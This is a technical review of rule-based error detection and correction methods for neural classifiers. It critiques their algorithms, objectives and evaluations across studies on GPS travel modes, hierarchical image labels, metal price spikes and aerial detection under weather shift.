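CorrRuleLearn, the correction algorithm, builds one rule for each new class. Its candidates are pairs of a condition and an original class, such as "the 'drive' classifier outputs yes" and "bike". It first removes every pair whose confidence is no higher than the new class's existing precision, which is consistent with the limit on relabelling that Shakarian and colleagues later proved. It then sorts the remaining pairs by confidence and goes through them once while maintaining two sets, one that starts empty and one that starts with all the pairs. For each pair, it compares how confidence would change if it added the pair to the growing set or removed it from the shrinking set, and makes the better change. Finally, it discards the rule if the rule's confidence doesn't exceed the new class's precision.

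Suppose the data contain 160 car journeys, and the model outputs "drive" for 150 journeys, of which 120 are correct, giving a precision of 0.80. Two pairs would change an output to "drive". The first covers 10 journeys labelled "train" that are faster than any train in the training data, and all 10 are car journeys. The second covers 10 journeys labelled "bike" that the "drive" classifier identifies as "drive", and 9 of them are car journeys. CorrRuleLearn accepts the first pair, which has a confidence of 1.0. Adding the second would lower the rule's confidence to 19/20 = 0.95, so the algorithm drops it.

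That is the wrong decision for "drive". With the accepted pair alone, precision is 130/160, or about 0.813, and recall is also 0.813. Using both pairs would raise precision to 139/170, or about 0.818, and recall to 0.869. The algorithm makes this mistake because it maximises confidence, based on an incorrect theorem that precision and recall both rise if and only if confidence does. The 2025 version still contains the theorem.

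The 2023 version also claimed that confidence is submodular and that the search therefore comes within about a third of the best possible confidence. But confidence does not have the diminishing returns that submodularity requires. Adding a perfectly reliable pair to a rule with a confidence of 1.0 changes nothing, while adding it to a larger rule that contains some unreliable pairs can raise confidence a lot. The 2025 version drops the claim and calls the method heuristic.

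DetCorrRuleLearn combines the two algorithms. It runs DetRuleLearn for every class and pairs each selected condition with that class. CorrRuleLearn receives only these pairs as candidates. This order protects recall because, although relabelling a "bus" output as "drive" could remove a correct "bus" answer, the detection rule has already discarded that output and counted it against the budget.

In the bus example, the detection rule gives two pairs, "fast and bus" and "railway and bus". Of the 30 fast trips, 14 were car journeys, so the confidence for "drive" is 0.47, which is too low against a precision of 0.80. Even if all 15 wrong outputs along railway lines were train journeys, the confidence for "train" would be only 0.75. All 40 flagged trips therefore stay "unknown" unless the model's precision for "train" is below 0.75.

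### Accuracy on tracks from familiar classes

In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the data split affected accuracy far more than the rules did. Earlier studies had cut tracks into overlapping sequences and assigned them at random to training and test data, so parts of one journey could end up in both, and a network could do well by recognising journeys from its training data. With such a split, the LRCN labelled 95.2% of test sequences correctly. Its accuracy was 74.7% when Xi and colleagues prevented any overlap and kept the same traveller's earlier behaviour out of the training data.

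Xi and colleagues used this stricter split, with 80% of the data for training, for their main accuracy results. The rules raised accuracy from 0.747 to 0.760 for the LRCN and from 0.751 to 0.763 for the LRCNa, but left it at 0.755 for the CNN. Xi and colleagues give the gains as 1.7% and 1.6%, but these are relative figures, equivalent to 12 or 13 more correct answers per thousand tracks.

Across six ways of splitting the data, the rules improved accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons and never reduced it. That consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but the results include no error bars or repeated runs. The largest gain was two percentage points, for the LRCNa.

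It is unclear whether the rules themselves account for the improvement. The system with rules contains five more trained networks than the base model alone, and combining several networks often improves accuracy a little. Xi and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, in which the same six networks would vote without the rules.

### Near-perfect detection and almost no gain

In the table, the detection scores look much better than the accuracy results. The last column, which is calculated rather than reported, shows the accuracy to expect if the detection scores held on the test tracks and every flagged label were replaced with a random one of the other four.

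| Network | Error precision | Error recall | Error F1 | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.81 |
| LRCNa | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.81 |
| LRCN | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.80 |

Out of 1,000 test tracks, the CNN labels 245 wrongly. A detector with these scores would flag about 241 of them and only 3 correct outputs. Random relabelling would fix a quarter of the 241, or about 60, and make the 3 correct outputs wrong, for a net gain of 57, while the learned correction rules gained nothing.

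The gap is too large to be explained only by detection being easier than correction. To raise accuracy, a new label only has to be right more often than the old one, and here the old label would be right for about one flagged output in a hundred. CorrRuleLearn is strict and may leave many flagged outputs as "unknown", but most of the conditions are positive results from the auxiliary classifiers, which also name a class. If "bus" was almost always wrong when the "train" classifier gave a positive result, "train" should often have been the right replacement.

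The more likely explanation is that the two sets of results come from different data. Xi and colleagues state that they measured accuracy on the test set. For detection, they say only that the rules were learned from the same training data as the model, and they don't name the data on which they scored the flags. They also don't give the value of ε. If they scored the flags on training tracks, that would explain the high numbers, because the auxiliary classifiers were trained on the true labels of those tracks and could have memorised many of them. A classifier that has memorised a track's label as "train" will catch a wrong "bus" label on it every time, but will be much less useful on a new track.

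If the scores hold on fresh tracks, the CNN could decline to classify the roughly 24% of tracks that the rules flag and be right about 99% of the time on the others. Xi and colleagues don't mention this figure, though it would be their best result. Their code is public, so running the detection rules on the held-out tracks would show whether the scores hold. Until someone does this, 0.984 is weak evidence of how many errors the rules would catch in use. In a later study of image classifiers, the same learner detected errors much less well, and the group wrote a new one that optimizes for error F1 directly.

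### Two classes missing from training

Scooters and auto-rickshaws motivated the project, and Xi and colleagues simulated these unfamiliar vehicles by leaving two of the five classes, walk and drive, out of the networks' training data. The networks could then label walks and car journeys only as bike, bus or train, so all of these labels were wrong.

At first, the rules were also learned without any examples of the missing classes. Accuracy still rose by 6.41% for the LRCNa, 8.51% for the LRCN and 7.76% for the CNN. Xi and colleagues attribute the gains to error detection, since no correction rule could assign "walk" or "drive".

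The meaning of these gains depends on how "unknown" was scored, which is not explained. Suppose a network that has never seen walks or car journeys is tested on 1,000 tracks, 400 of which are walks or car journeys. It labels 450 of the other 600 correctly, so its accuracy is 0.45. A rule then flags 100 of the 400 as "unknown". If "unknown" counts as wrong, accuracy stays at 0.45. If it counts as correct for a class the network has never seen, accuracy rises to 0.55. If flagged tracks are excluded, accuracy rises to 450/900 = 0.50. Detection alone can raise accuracy only under the last two methods, and the gain then comes from withholding wrong answers, not from labelling more tracks correctly. Withholding wrong answers is still useful in a system that will encounter unfamiliar types of transport.

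Xi and colleagues then gave the rule learner some labelled tracks from the missing classes, without changing the base networks. With 20% of the available samples, accuracy reached about 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17 to 18%. Correction rules could now assign "walk" and "drive", so the gains may include tracks relabelled correctly. The method needed nothing from the base networks except their outputs, which supports using it to adapt models that cannot be retrained.

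The comparison favours the rules, however, because the system that used them had learned from labelled walks and car journeys, while the base networks had never seen any. The obvious alternative, retraining or fine-tuning the networks on the same samples, wasn't tested. A fifth of the samples may also be far more than a handful, although Xi and colleagues call the setting "few-shot". They don't say whether the auxiliary classifiers for "walk" and "drive" were trained on those samples too. If they were, much of the improvement may come from two new networks that can recognise the missing classes, with the rules only determining when to use their predictions.

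The reported gains over the LRCN also changed between versions. In 2023, they were 5.2% without examples of the missing classes and 23.9% with them. In 2025, the figure was higher without examples and lower with them, and the later version doesn't explain the change.

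## Image classifiers with two levels of labels

In 2024, Kricheli and colleagues applied the rules to photographs instead of GPS tracks and replaced the algorithm that learns them. Their models give every image two labels, a fine one for the exact type, such as "T-72", and a coarse one for the group, such as "tank". Researchers call this task hierarchical multi-label classification. Systems for it usually receive a list in advance of which types belong to which group, but the rule learner uses only the models' outputs and the true labels.

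Kricheli and colleagues collected and published 9,444 pictures of military vehicles and tested on 1,621 of them. The released version, leibnitz-lab's *military_vehicles*, has 24 fine classes, all Soviet or Russian designs and many hard to tell apart. The other two datasets are subsets of public photo collections, with 50 classes from ImageNet and 36 from OpenImages. The 50 ImageNet classes seem to include the coarse ones, since an older description of the group's software, lab-v2's *PyEDCR*, lists 42 fine ImageNet classes.

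Each class has dozens of candidate conditions, which come from three sources. The first is the base model's own label at the other level, so every fine label is a candidate condition for the class "tank". The second is a secondary model that does the same task. The third is a set of yes-or-no classifiers for single classes, as in the GPS study.

### Why class precision is the wrong target

DetRuleLearn, the algorithm from the GPS study, is designed to raise the precision of a class while limiting the loss of recall. By contrast, a good error detector's flags should be right and cover most of the errors, and these two aims can conflict.

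Suppose a model labels 100 images "tank", 70 of them correctly, and the data contain 100 images of tanks. The learner has three candidate conditions. The "contradiction" condition holds when the fine label is not a type of tank. The "second model" condition holds when the secondary model's coarse label is not "tank". The "classifier" condition holds when the yes-or-no classifier for tanks outputs "no".

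| Rule | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Class precision after | Error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| Contradiction | 9 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Contradiction or second model | 21 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| All three conditions | 24 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The classifier condition adds 12 flags, of which only 3 are right. Class precision still rises, because an error rate of 3 in 12 is higher than the 9 in 74 among the outputs that the smaller rule does not flag. A learner that maximises class precision would therefore add this condition to the other two.

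The recall budget ε is meant to prevent this, but someone has to choose its value. With ε = 0.04, DetRuleLearn would select only the second-model condition, for an error F1 of 0.64. With 0.05 the algorithm would find the best rule in the table, and with 0.15 it would select all three conditions.

One value of ε also can't suit every class, because the number of correct outputs a rule may discard depends on how many true members the class has, not on how many errors the model makes. If two classes have 100 true members each and ε = 0.05, a rule may discard up to 5 correct outputs in either. If the model makes 50 errors in one class and the rule catches them all, at least 50 of 55 flags are right. If the model makes 5 errors in the other and the rule catches them all, as few as 5 of 10 flags may be right.

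### RatioDetRuleLearn

Kricheli and colleagues' algorithm, RatioDetRuleLearn, maximises error F1 directly. They call the approach focused EDR. For one class, let E be the number of wrong outputs. For a set of conditions S, let BOD(S) be the number of outputs that the rule flags and POS(S) the number of those that are wrong. With error precision POS/BOD and error recall POS/E, error F1 simplifies to

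$$F_1(S) = \frac{2\,\text{POS}(S)}{\text{BOD}(S) + E}$$

The ratio that Kricheli and colleagues maximise omits the factor 2 in F1, but the same set of conditions maximises both. Their conference poster describes the target as the F1 of the class after the rule is applied, a different quantity that could favour a different rule.

The counts above and below the line both have diminishing returns, the submodularity that Xi and colleagues relied on. *Algorithms for Optimizing the Ratio of Submodular Functions* (2016) studied how to optimise such ratios. RatioDetRuleLearn adapts a greedy method from that work, GreedRatio, which runs as follows when the task is to choose conditions:

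1. For each condition, count the outputs it would newly flag and the errors it would newly catch.
2. Add the condition with the fewest new flags per new error.
3. Drop every condition that would catch no new error.
4. Repeat until no conditions remain, then return the best of all the rules built along the way.

In the tank example, the contradiction condition raises 10 flags to catch 9 errors, or 1.11 flags per error. The rate is 1.25 for the second model and 1.67 for the classifier, so the algorithm adds the contradiction condition first. It adds the second model next, because 16 more flags would catch 12 new errors, a better rate than the classifier's 25 for 13. The classifier comes last, with 12 more flags for 3 new errors. This produces the three rules in the table, and the algorithm returns the middle one. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to choose ε, and its third step removes the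 useless conditions that DetRuleLearn can add when it has budget left.

A condition raises F1 exactly when the share of errors among its new flags exceeds half the current F1. The classifier fails this test because 3 of its 12 new flags are errors, a share of 0.25, while half the current F1 of 0.75 is 0.375.

The search can still miss the best rule. Qian, Shi and colleagues, in *Optimizing Ratio of Monotone Set Functions* (2017), prove a bound that, applied here, guarantees at least 1/m of the best possible F1, where m is the number of conditions in the best rule. The guarantee is stronger when the conditions overlap less. They also construct a case in which GreedRatio fails. In a small version, three conditions each flag 15 errors and 1 correct output, without overlapping, and together they catch all 45 errors. A fourth condition flags 6 of the errors from each of the three, plus one more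 correct output. Its flags are right 18 times out of 19, slightly better than 15 out of 16 for each of the others, so the algorithm picks it first and can never remove it. The final rule has one unnecessary false alarm and an F1 of 0.957 instead of 0.968. The loss is small, and trying every combination is impractical with dozens of conditions per class.

### How well the rules found errors

Kricheli and colleagues compared the new algorithm with DetRuleLearn and with a neural network trained to predict whether the base model is wrong, an approach like that of Daftry and colleagues. The table gives error F1 in percent.

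| Dataset | RatioDetRuleLearn | DetRuleLearn | Neural error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 83.2 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 77.8 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 65.8 | 46.5 | 63.7 |

The new objective matters most on OpenImages, where DetRuleLearn does far worse than the neural detector and RatioDetRuleLearn does slightly better. On the vehicles, the two rule learners are nearly tied. These are single figures without error bars, and the ImageNet score matches the output of one run shown on PyPI's *PyEDCR*, the download page for the group's software. With roughly 740 errors in the vehicle test set, the random choice of test images alone makes the share of errors caught uncertain by more than a percentage point. The differences of 0.6 points on vehicles and 2.1 on OpenImages are therefore weak evidence, but the 19-point gap on OpenImages is very unlikely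 to be due to chance.

In the ImageNet run, about 545 of the 2,100 test outputs were wrong. The rules flagged 496 outputs, 405 of them correctly, for an error precision of 0.82 and an error recall of 0.74. An operator who discarded every flagged output would lose 91 correct ones and still accept 140 wrong ones. These counts also reproduce the accuracy figures on the page, so the ImageNet score comes from pooling all outputs, although the poster describes an average across classes.

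F1 scores for different datasets aren't directly comparable, because the score depends on how common errors are. If the vehicle model is wrong about 46% of the time, a detector that flags every output gets an F1 of 0.63. On ImageNet, where 26% of the outputs were wrong, the same detector gets 0.41. So although the ImageNet score is lower than the vehicle score, it exceeds this baseline by more.

As in the GPS study, the rules used additional networks. The ImageNet base model was the small version of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network from Meta, and the secondary model was the large version. Kricheli and colleagues describe the secondary model as the weaker of the two, which is possible, since PyPI lists 2 passes through the training data for it and 8 for the base model. Even so, disagreement with a larger network is probably a good sign of error on its own. A simple baseline would flag every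 image on which the two networks disagree. Kricheli and colleagues compared only the two rule learners and the neural detector, so it is unclear how much the choice of conditions adds to that baseline.

### How many errors show up as contradictions

A contradictory pair of labels, such as "T-72" and "self-propelled artillery", always contains an error because no vehicle is both. Shakarian and colleagues consider this a particular strength. They call a condition "distribution invariant" if it remains error detecting across a set of data distributions, and they argue that logical inconsistency clearly qualifies.

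That is true of the pair but not necessarily of the rule for one class, because a conflict doesn't show which label is wrong. If the coarse labels were nearly always right on new data and the fine labels often wrong, a rule that rejects the coarse label "tank" whenever the labels conflict would mostly discard correct answers.

The bigger limitation is that most errors cause no contradiction. If the model mistakes a T-72 for a T-80, it can still output "tank", and the two labels agree. They also agree if it mistakes an armoured troop carrier for a tank at both levels. On the vehicle test set, only 126 of the 1,621 outputs had contradictory labels. Fine-label accuracy was 54.35%, so about 740 fine labels were wrong, and contradictions could reveal at most 126 of them, or 17%. Flagging only the contradictions would therefore give an error F1 of at most about 29%, far below the reported 83.2%.

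The ImageNet run leads to the same conclusion. PyPI lists 133 contradictions, about a quarter of the 545 wrong outputs. The rules caught 405 errors, so they caught at least 272 through conditions other than a contradiction, such as the secondary model's labels and the yes-or-no classifiers. Shakarian (2026) later classed this study among the consistency-based approaches. That description fits the constraints the study recovered better than its detection scores.

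Contradictions are also hard to repair. The ImageNet model got 492 fine labels wrong. If an output counts as wrong when either label is wrong, the other 53 of the 545 wrong outputs had a correct fine label and a wrong coarse one. Those two labels always contradict each other, so these 53 are among the 133 contradictions. In the other 80, the fine label was wrong, and sometimes the coarse label was too. Changing the coarse label to match the fine one would therefore rely on a wrong fine label in 60% of the contradictions. Shakarian and colleagues list using consistency to correct errors as an open question.

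### From rules to constraints

A learned rule can serve as a constraint only if its condition is one of the base model's own labels. For example, an image can't be labeled both "tank" and "BMP-1", because the BMP-1 is an infantry fighting vehicle. A rule that depends on the secondary model reflects a difference between the two networks rather than a fact about vehicles.

In the ImageNet run on PyPI, every constraint the rules recovered was true, and they recovered 59% of all the true constraints, for a constraint F1 of 74.5%. The gaps are unsurprising, because the learner can discover that a pair is forbidden only if the model has output it. A more accurate base model makes fewer contradictions and so reveals fewer constraints.

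The greedy search can also produce false constraints, because it doesn't check which pairs of labels are compatible. At an F1 of 0.78, a condition is worth adding if at least 39% of the predictions it newly flags are wrong. If a model were wrong about half of the images it labels both "T-90" and "tank", the search could adopt that pair and produce the false constraint that a T-90 is not a tank. This didn't happen on ImageNet, where constraint precision was perfect.

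Kricheli and colleagues also added noise to a fraction of the classes during training, measured accuracy and constraint F1, and concluded that the method tolerates noise. Moderate noise should do limited damage because the learner counts errors over many images. Suppose 10% of a model's "T-90" and "tank" outputs are actually wrong. If random corruption changes a fifth of the true labels, about 28% of these outputs appear wrong, which is still below the 39% threshold. If it changes two fifths, about 46% appear wrong, and the learner could add a false constraint. Truly forbidden pairs already have high error rates, so in this simple example, noise would add false constraints before it removed true ones.

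The claim that the method recovers constraints "without prior knowledge" is open to a more basic objection. To learn rules for both levels, the method needs the true fine and coarse labels of its training images, and those labels already contain the hierarchy. Someone could recover all the constraints without using any model errors, by counting which pairs of labels occur together and finding that every T-72 is also a tank and no BMP-1 is. *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (2020) had already learned constraints from labels, using a medical image dataset with 10,000 training examples and four levels of labels.

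Error rules would have an advantage if true labels existed for only one level. With data on which "tank" labels are wrong, a learning algorithm can detect that the errors coincide with the output "BMP-1", even without records of the exact vehicle types. Kricheli and colleagues had true labels for both levels, so their experiments don't test this case. The rules also show which contradictions a particular model tends to produce, which a table of true labels can't show.

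### Retraining with the learned constraints

Instead of correction rules, Kricheli and colleagues used the constraints to train the classifier again. They used Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a method that gives logical statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1 so that a neural network can learn to satisfy them. In a common version, if the network assigns probability p to "T-72" and q to "self-propelled artillery", the truth of "not both" is

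$$1 - p\,q$$

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the constraint is true to degree 0.70. If q falls to 0.1, the degree rises to 0.94. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for constraints that are not fully true. Because the penalty shrinks when either probability falls, training relies on the classification loss, computed from the labelled images, to determine which label is wrong.

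Fine-label accuracy rose from 54.35% to 62.43% on the vehicles, but only from 85.76% to 86.29% on ImageNet. Coarse-label accuracy improved and the number of contradictions fell in all cases.

The vehicle gain is about 131 more correct images out of 1,621, far too large to be an accident of which images were in the test set. The model originally made only 126 contradictions, so even correcting the fine label in all of them would not account for the gain. Retraining must also have improved outputs whose labels already agreed. The constraints could have done this by changing what the network learns about vehicles in general, but so could more training. The comparison therefore isolates the constraints only if the baseline network trained for just as long. A third network, trained with the complete true hierarchy, would show how much accuracy was lost to the missing constraints.

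On ImageNet, the baseline produced only 25 contradictions, so the constraints had little to correct. The improvement was about 11 images in 2,100, and training the same network twice could easily produce a difference of that size. This baseline was much better than the ImageNet model on PyPI, which had a fine-label accuracy of 76.57% and produced 133 contradictions. The detection score and the retraining result for ImageNet therefore seem to come from two different base models.

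## Metal price spikes

In the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, every condition is the output of another neural network that performs the same task as the base model. Each network receives a window of past daily prices for a metal and classifies the next day's price as either "spike" or "no spike".

A spike is a price more than two standard deviations above or below the average, with both figures calculated over a rolling 20 days. A price must therefore move further to count as a spike when the market has been volatile. If a metal has averaged $30,000 a tonne with a standard deviation of $200, a price of $30,500 is a spike, although it is less than 2% above the average. If the standard deviation were $2,000, the price would have to rise above $34,000 to count as a spike.

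If prices were normally distributed around their average, about 5% of days would be spikes. The reported rates are 14% for copper and nickel, 15% for cobalt and 19% for magnesium. Trends probably explain part of the difference. A price that climbs steadily for weeks is always near the top of its 20-day range, so a small extra rise takes it past the limit, often for several days in a row.

The data are daily opening prices from 2020 to 2023, with 1,039 days for cobalt, 1,008 for copper, 1,006 for nickel and 716 for magnesium. Lee and colleagues sorted the prices by date, trained on the first 60% and tested on the rest, which leaves about 416 test days for cobalt and 286 for magnesium. Splitting by date largely avoids the overlap between training and test data that inflated scores in earlier GPS studies.

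### Other networks as conditions

Lee and colleagues used 32 network designs: 12 convolutional networks (CNNs), 12 CNNs with attention, and 8 recurrent networks, which process the prices in order. Designs of the same type differ only in settings such as the number of filters. One trained network serves as the base model, and the outputs of the others serve as conditions. One learned rule outputs "spike" when the base model doesn't but the network CNN1 does:

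$$\text{corr}_{\text{spike}}(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_{\text{no spike}}(x) \wedge \text{cond}_{\text{CNN1}}(x)$$

There were 744 candidate conditions, far more than 32, presumably because each design was trained with several other settings. Many of these networks predicted spikes poorly, so Lee and colleagues kept only the 200 with the highest F1 on the training data.

Their algorithm, MPSCRuleLearn, then runs the two learners from the GPS study. DetRuleLearn finds conditions under which a "no spike" prediction is likely to be wrong, while limiting the loss of recall for that class. CorrRuleLearn finds conditions under which the prediction should change to "spike". With only two classes, rejecting "no spike" means predicting "spike", so detection and correction become one step.

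The rules never change "spike" to "no spike", so recall for spikes cannot fall, but all the base model's false alarms remain. The system outputs "spike" whenever the base model or any selected network does. Once the rules are learned, swapping the base model with one of the selected networks would therefore not change any output. The choice of base model only affects which networks the algorithm selects.

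*On Ensemble Learning* (2021) lists the same operation, taking the maximum of several classifiers' scores, among its generic examples of how to combine them. If "spike" is 1 and "no spike" is 0, the maximum is 1 whenever at least one network outputs 1. The rule learner adds a way of choosing the networks.

### Results for the four metals

For each metal, the table shows the base network with the highest F1, before and after the rules are applied. The last two columns are calculated from the percentage changes Lee and colleagues report, which match whole numbers of days.

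| Metal | Precision | Recall | F1 | Extra spikes found | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 15 | 5 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 10 | 6 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 7 | 4 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gain, for cobalt, comes from only around a dozen days. The base network found 51 of 78 spikes in the test period, and the system with rules found 66. These counts don't quite fit the stated spike rate of 15%, which would give about 62 spikes and a gain of 12.

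The rules changed 20 cobalt outputs, 15 of them correctly. If correct and incorrect changes were equally likely and the days were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. For magnesium's split of 10 to 6, the figure is about 45%. But the days aren't independent, because one price movement can produce a run of spikes. The 15 extra cobalt spikes may therefore come from only a few episodes.

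F1 is also easy to raise in this setting, because a network that misses half the spikes leaves a lot of room for improvement. For nickel, just over a quarter of the extra alarms had to be correct for F1 to rise (half the network's original F1, as with the image classifiers). The rules easily exceeded that threshold, catching seven more spikes with four more false alarms.

Lee and colleagues report gains of up to 6.42% in precision, 29.41% in recall and 13.24% in F1 in their abstract. All three are relative gains. The precision gain came from a nickel network whose precision rose from 0.37 to 0.40, while the most precise nickel network reached 0.66 without rules.

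### When the base model is too precise to correct

The most precise cobalt network was right in 94% of its alarms but found only 19% of the spikes, and the rules changed none of its outputs. One reason is that CorrRuleLearn accepts a condition only if its confidence exceeds the base model's precision, a standard almost no network can meet when the base model is this precise. DetRuleLearn has no such requirement, but its recall budget was probably too small for any condition to fit. Lee and colleagues don't give the value of ε.

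The cobalt network in the table produced 62 alarms, 51 of them correct. Adding all of these to the cautious network's 16 alarms would have raised its F1 from 0.32 to at least 0.72, even if the two networks' correct alarms overlapped as much as possible. The precision requirement protects the network's precision, which matters little when it misses four spikes in five.

In a longer version of the study, Lee and colleagues tried a second filter for the candidates, which keeps every network with a training F1 above 0.5. For cobalt, this gave a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.81, both slightly lower than with the best 200. But precision rose to 0.85, and the reported percentages correspond to ten extra spikes with no extra false alarms. Someone who acts on every alarm might well prefer this result. The filter also let the rules improve the most precise copper network, whose recall rose from 0.52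 to 0.57.

### Which networks contributed

Lee and colleagues also removed groups of networks from the candidates to see which ones mattered. Removing the recurrent networks made little or no difference. For one magnesium model, removing the CNNs with attention cut recall by 13% and precision by 1%, while removing the other plain CNNs cut recall by 6%. They also tested a cobalt model, a different plain CNN from the one in the table. Removing the plain CNNs cut its recall by 19%, and removing the CNNs with attention cut it by 18%. Precision rose slightly in both cases.

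Since the conditions are joined by "or", a spike that both groups found would still be found if either group were removed. The two cobalt losses therefore suggest that each group found many spikes that the other missed. This fits Shakarian and colleagues' explanation that recall rose because precise models identify different phenomena. Plain CNNs also helped to correct another plain CNN, which shows that quite small differences in design can make a second network useful.

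These tests show that additional networks help. They don't show that learned rules are a good way to combine them.

### Voting and trained combiners

Neither version of the study compares the rules with another way of combining the same networks. The obvious alternative is a majority vote, and a hypothetical example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose three networks each find 60% of spikes and raise a false alarm on 3% of ordinary days, and their errors are independent. The test period has 60 spikes and 340 ordinary days.

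| System | Spikes found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 36 | 10 | 0.68 |
| "Spike" if any of the three outputs it | 56 | 30 | 0.77 |
| "Spike" if at least two output it | 39 | 1 | 0.78 |

Both combinations improve F1 about as much as the rules did for cobalt, without any rule learning. Real networks trained on the same prices would gain less because they tend to make the same mistakes. *On Ensemble Learning* notes that voting works best when the classifiers' outputs are not strongly correlated.

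The other missing comparison is with a trained combiner, as in stacking, where a second model learns to combine the outputs of the first ones. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, combined three types of classifier on ten datasets, using linear regression on the probabilities they gave each class. Stacking did better than the best single classifier on nine datasets and equally well on the tenth. It beat a majority vote on eight. Voting was competitive when the classifiers were about equally good but did poorly when one was far better than the others. On a vowel-recognition dataset, its error rate was 13.0%, compared with 2.5% for stacking.

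The metal networks vary widely in quality. One magnesium network found 99% of spikes with a precision of 0.20, barely above the spike rate, so it must have output "spike" almost every day. A vote among all the networks could do badly for this reason, and a fair test would use the same 200 networks that the rule learner received. Stacking might not win either, because the metal networks had only about 430 to 620 training days. Ting and Witten found significant gains from stacking over the best single classifier only on their four largest datasets, each with more than 3,000 examples, and poor results on two small ones.

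In stacking, the second model learns from predictions on examples that the first models did not see in training. Lee and colleagues instead trained the networks, chose the 200 conditions and learned the rules on the same days. Networks that memorised their training data would therefore look like reliable conditions, as may have happened in the GPS study. Training the networks on the earliest prices and learning the rules on later ones would reduce this problem but leave fewer days for each step.

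Lee and colleagues present the base networks with the best precision, recall and F1 among all those they trained, and they describe no separate validation data. If they chose by test scores, as seems likely, the selected networks were partly lucky, and all the scores in the table probably overstate performance on future prices. Nobody could have known in advance which network to choose. Selecting networks this way doesn't clearly favour the rules, because a lucky base model misses fewer spikes and leaves less to correct.

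Even simpler baselines are missing, such as predicting that a price outside the limits today will still be outside them tomorrow, since spikes often come in runs. *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning Model Complexity for Forecasting Non-Ferrous Metal Prices* (2026) gives another reason to test simple methods. Among the 13 network designs it compared for forecasting metal prices, a simple recurrent network did better than more complex hybrids. Forecasting a price differs from predicting a spike, but the result shows that added complexity doesn't always help with such data.

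### What the rules explain

Lee and colleagues present the rules as an explanation of which networks contributed to a prediction. If the alarms from CNN1 keep turning out to be false, for example, an operator can remove that condition without retraining anything. But the rules explain only the outputs they change. Of the 82 cobalt alarms in the final system, 62 came from the base network, so no rule explains them.

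The weights of a stacked model provide similar information. Ting and Witten could use theirs to see which classifier dominated the prediction of each class. A condition such as "CNN1 output 'spike'" also doesn't explain to a metal buyer why a spike is expected. Readability is therefore a weaker argument for the rules here than in the GPS study, where Xi and colleagues also had conditions about speed.

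*Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (Bastianin, Rossini and Zoso, 2026) uses monthly data to separate four causes of price changes in cobalt, copper and nickel: supply disruptions such as mine strikes, changes in the world economy, demand for products such as electric cars and solar panels, and other demand for the particular metal. The model measures demand for those products partly through Google searches. This demand affected prices gradually and for longer, especially for copper and nickel, while supply disruptions had faster, less persistent effects. A buyer deciding whether to wait for a lower price therefore needs to know what caused the increase. The model relies on assumptions about how each cause affects production and prices. It explains monthly movements but doesn't predict the next day's price, so it couldn't replace the spike detector.

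Conditions could add some of this information to the rules. Miller and Martínez (2026), in *The changing dynamics in global metal markets*, study the short-term volatility that trade announcements trigger. "A government announced a trade restriction on this metal today" would be a valid condition, and a rule that used it would give a buyer something to check. *Forecasting Commodity Price Shocks Using Temporal and Semantic Fusion of Prices Signals* (2025) trains a network on commodity prices and AI-written summaries of economic news, a related approach that doesn't use rules.

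Such conditions might also help when the market changes. All the networks in the price study were trained on the same few years of prices, so the base model and its correctors could all be wrong about an event unlike anything in those years. If they all output "no spike", no rule fires. A condition based on news could still be met, but the learner would need enough past announcements to estimate how often a spike followed, and four years may include only a handful.

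## Aerial object detectors in unfamiliar weather

Under distribution shift, a condition that coincided with errors in the training data may no longer do so, and there are no labelled examples from the new environment to check it against. The GPS study tested the rules on modes of travel not seen in training. Later studies keep the classes fixed and change the weather instead.

### When a condition survives a change of data

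The exact definition of distribution invariance that Shakarian and colleagues give covers a model, a class α and a set 𝒟 of distributions, such as aerial images in different kinds of weather. A condition qualifies if it is error detecting on every distribution d in the set:

$$\mathbf{P}(\alpha \text{ is true} \mid \text{output } \alpha,\ \text{condition},\ d) \;\le\; \mathbf{P}(\alpha \text{ is true} \mid \text{output } \alpha,\ d) \quad \text{for every } d \in \mathcal{D}$$

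Checking this by counting requires labelled examples from every distribution in 𝒟. A truly new environment has none, so a logical argument that covers all data would be valuable.

Shakarian and colleagues believe that contradictory labels provide such an argument. As with the image classifiers, though, a conflict doesn't show which label is wrong. Suppose a model outputs "tank" for 100 training images, 80 of them correctly. Ten of the 100 also get the incompatible fine label "BMP-1", and 3 of those 10 are tanks. Precision for "tank" is 0.30 among the contradictions and 0.80 overall, so the condition is error detecting.

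Now suppose haze hides the details that distinguish vehicle types. The fine labels get much worse, but "tank" is still right for 80 of 100 outputs. This time 40 of the outputs also carry "BMP-1", and 36 of those 40 are tanks. Discarding them would lower the precision of "tank" from 0.80 to 44/60, about 0.73. The contradiction still guarantees an error, but it is no longer error detecting for "tank".

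A weaker guarantee holds. When a model gives an object two incompatible labels, at most one is right, so the two labels' precisions among these contradictions add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or lower. If the model's overall precision on the new data is at least 0.5 for both classes, the contradiction is error detecting for at least one of the labels. But the unreliable label can change with the environment, and a rule learned in advance always rejects the same one.

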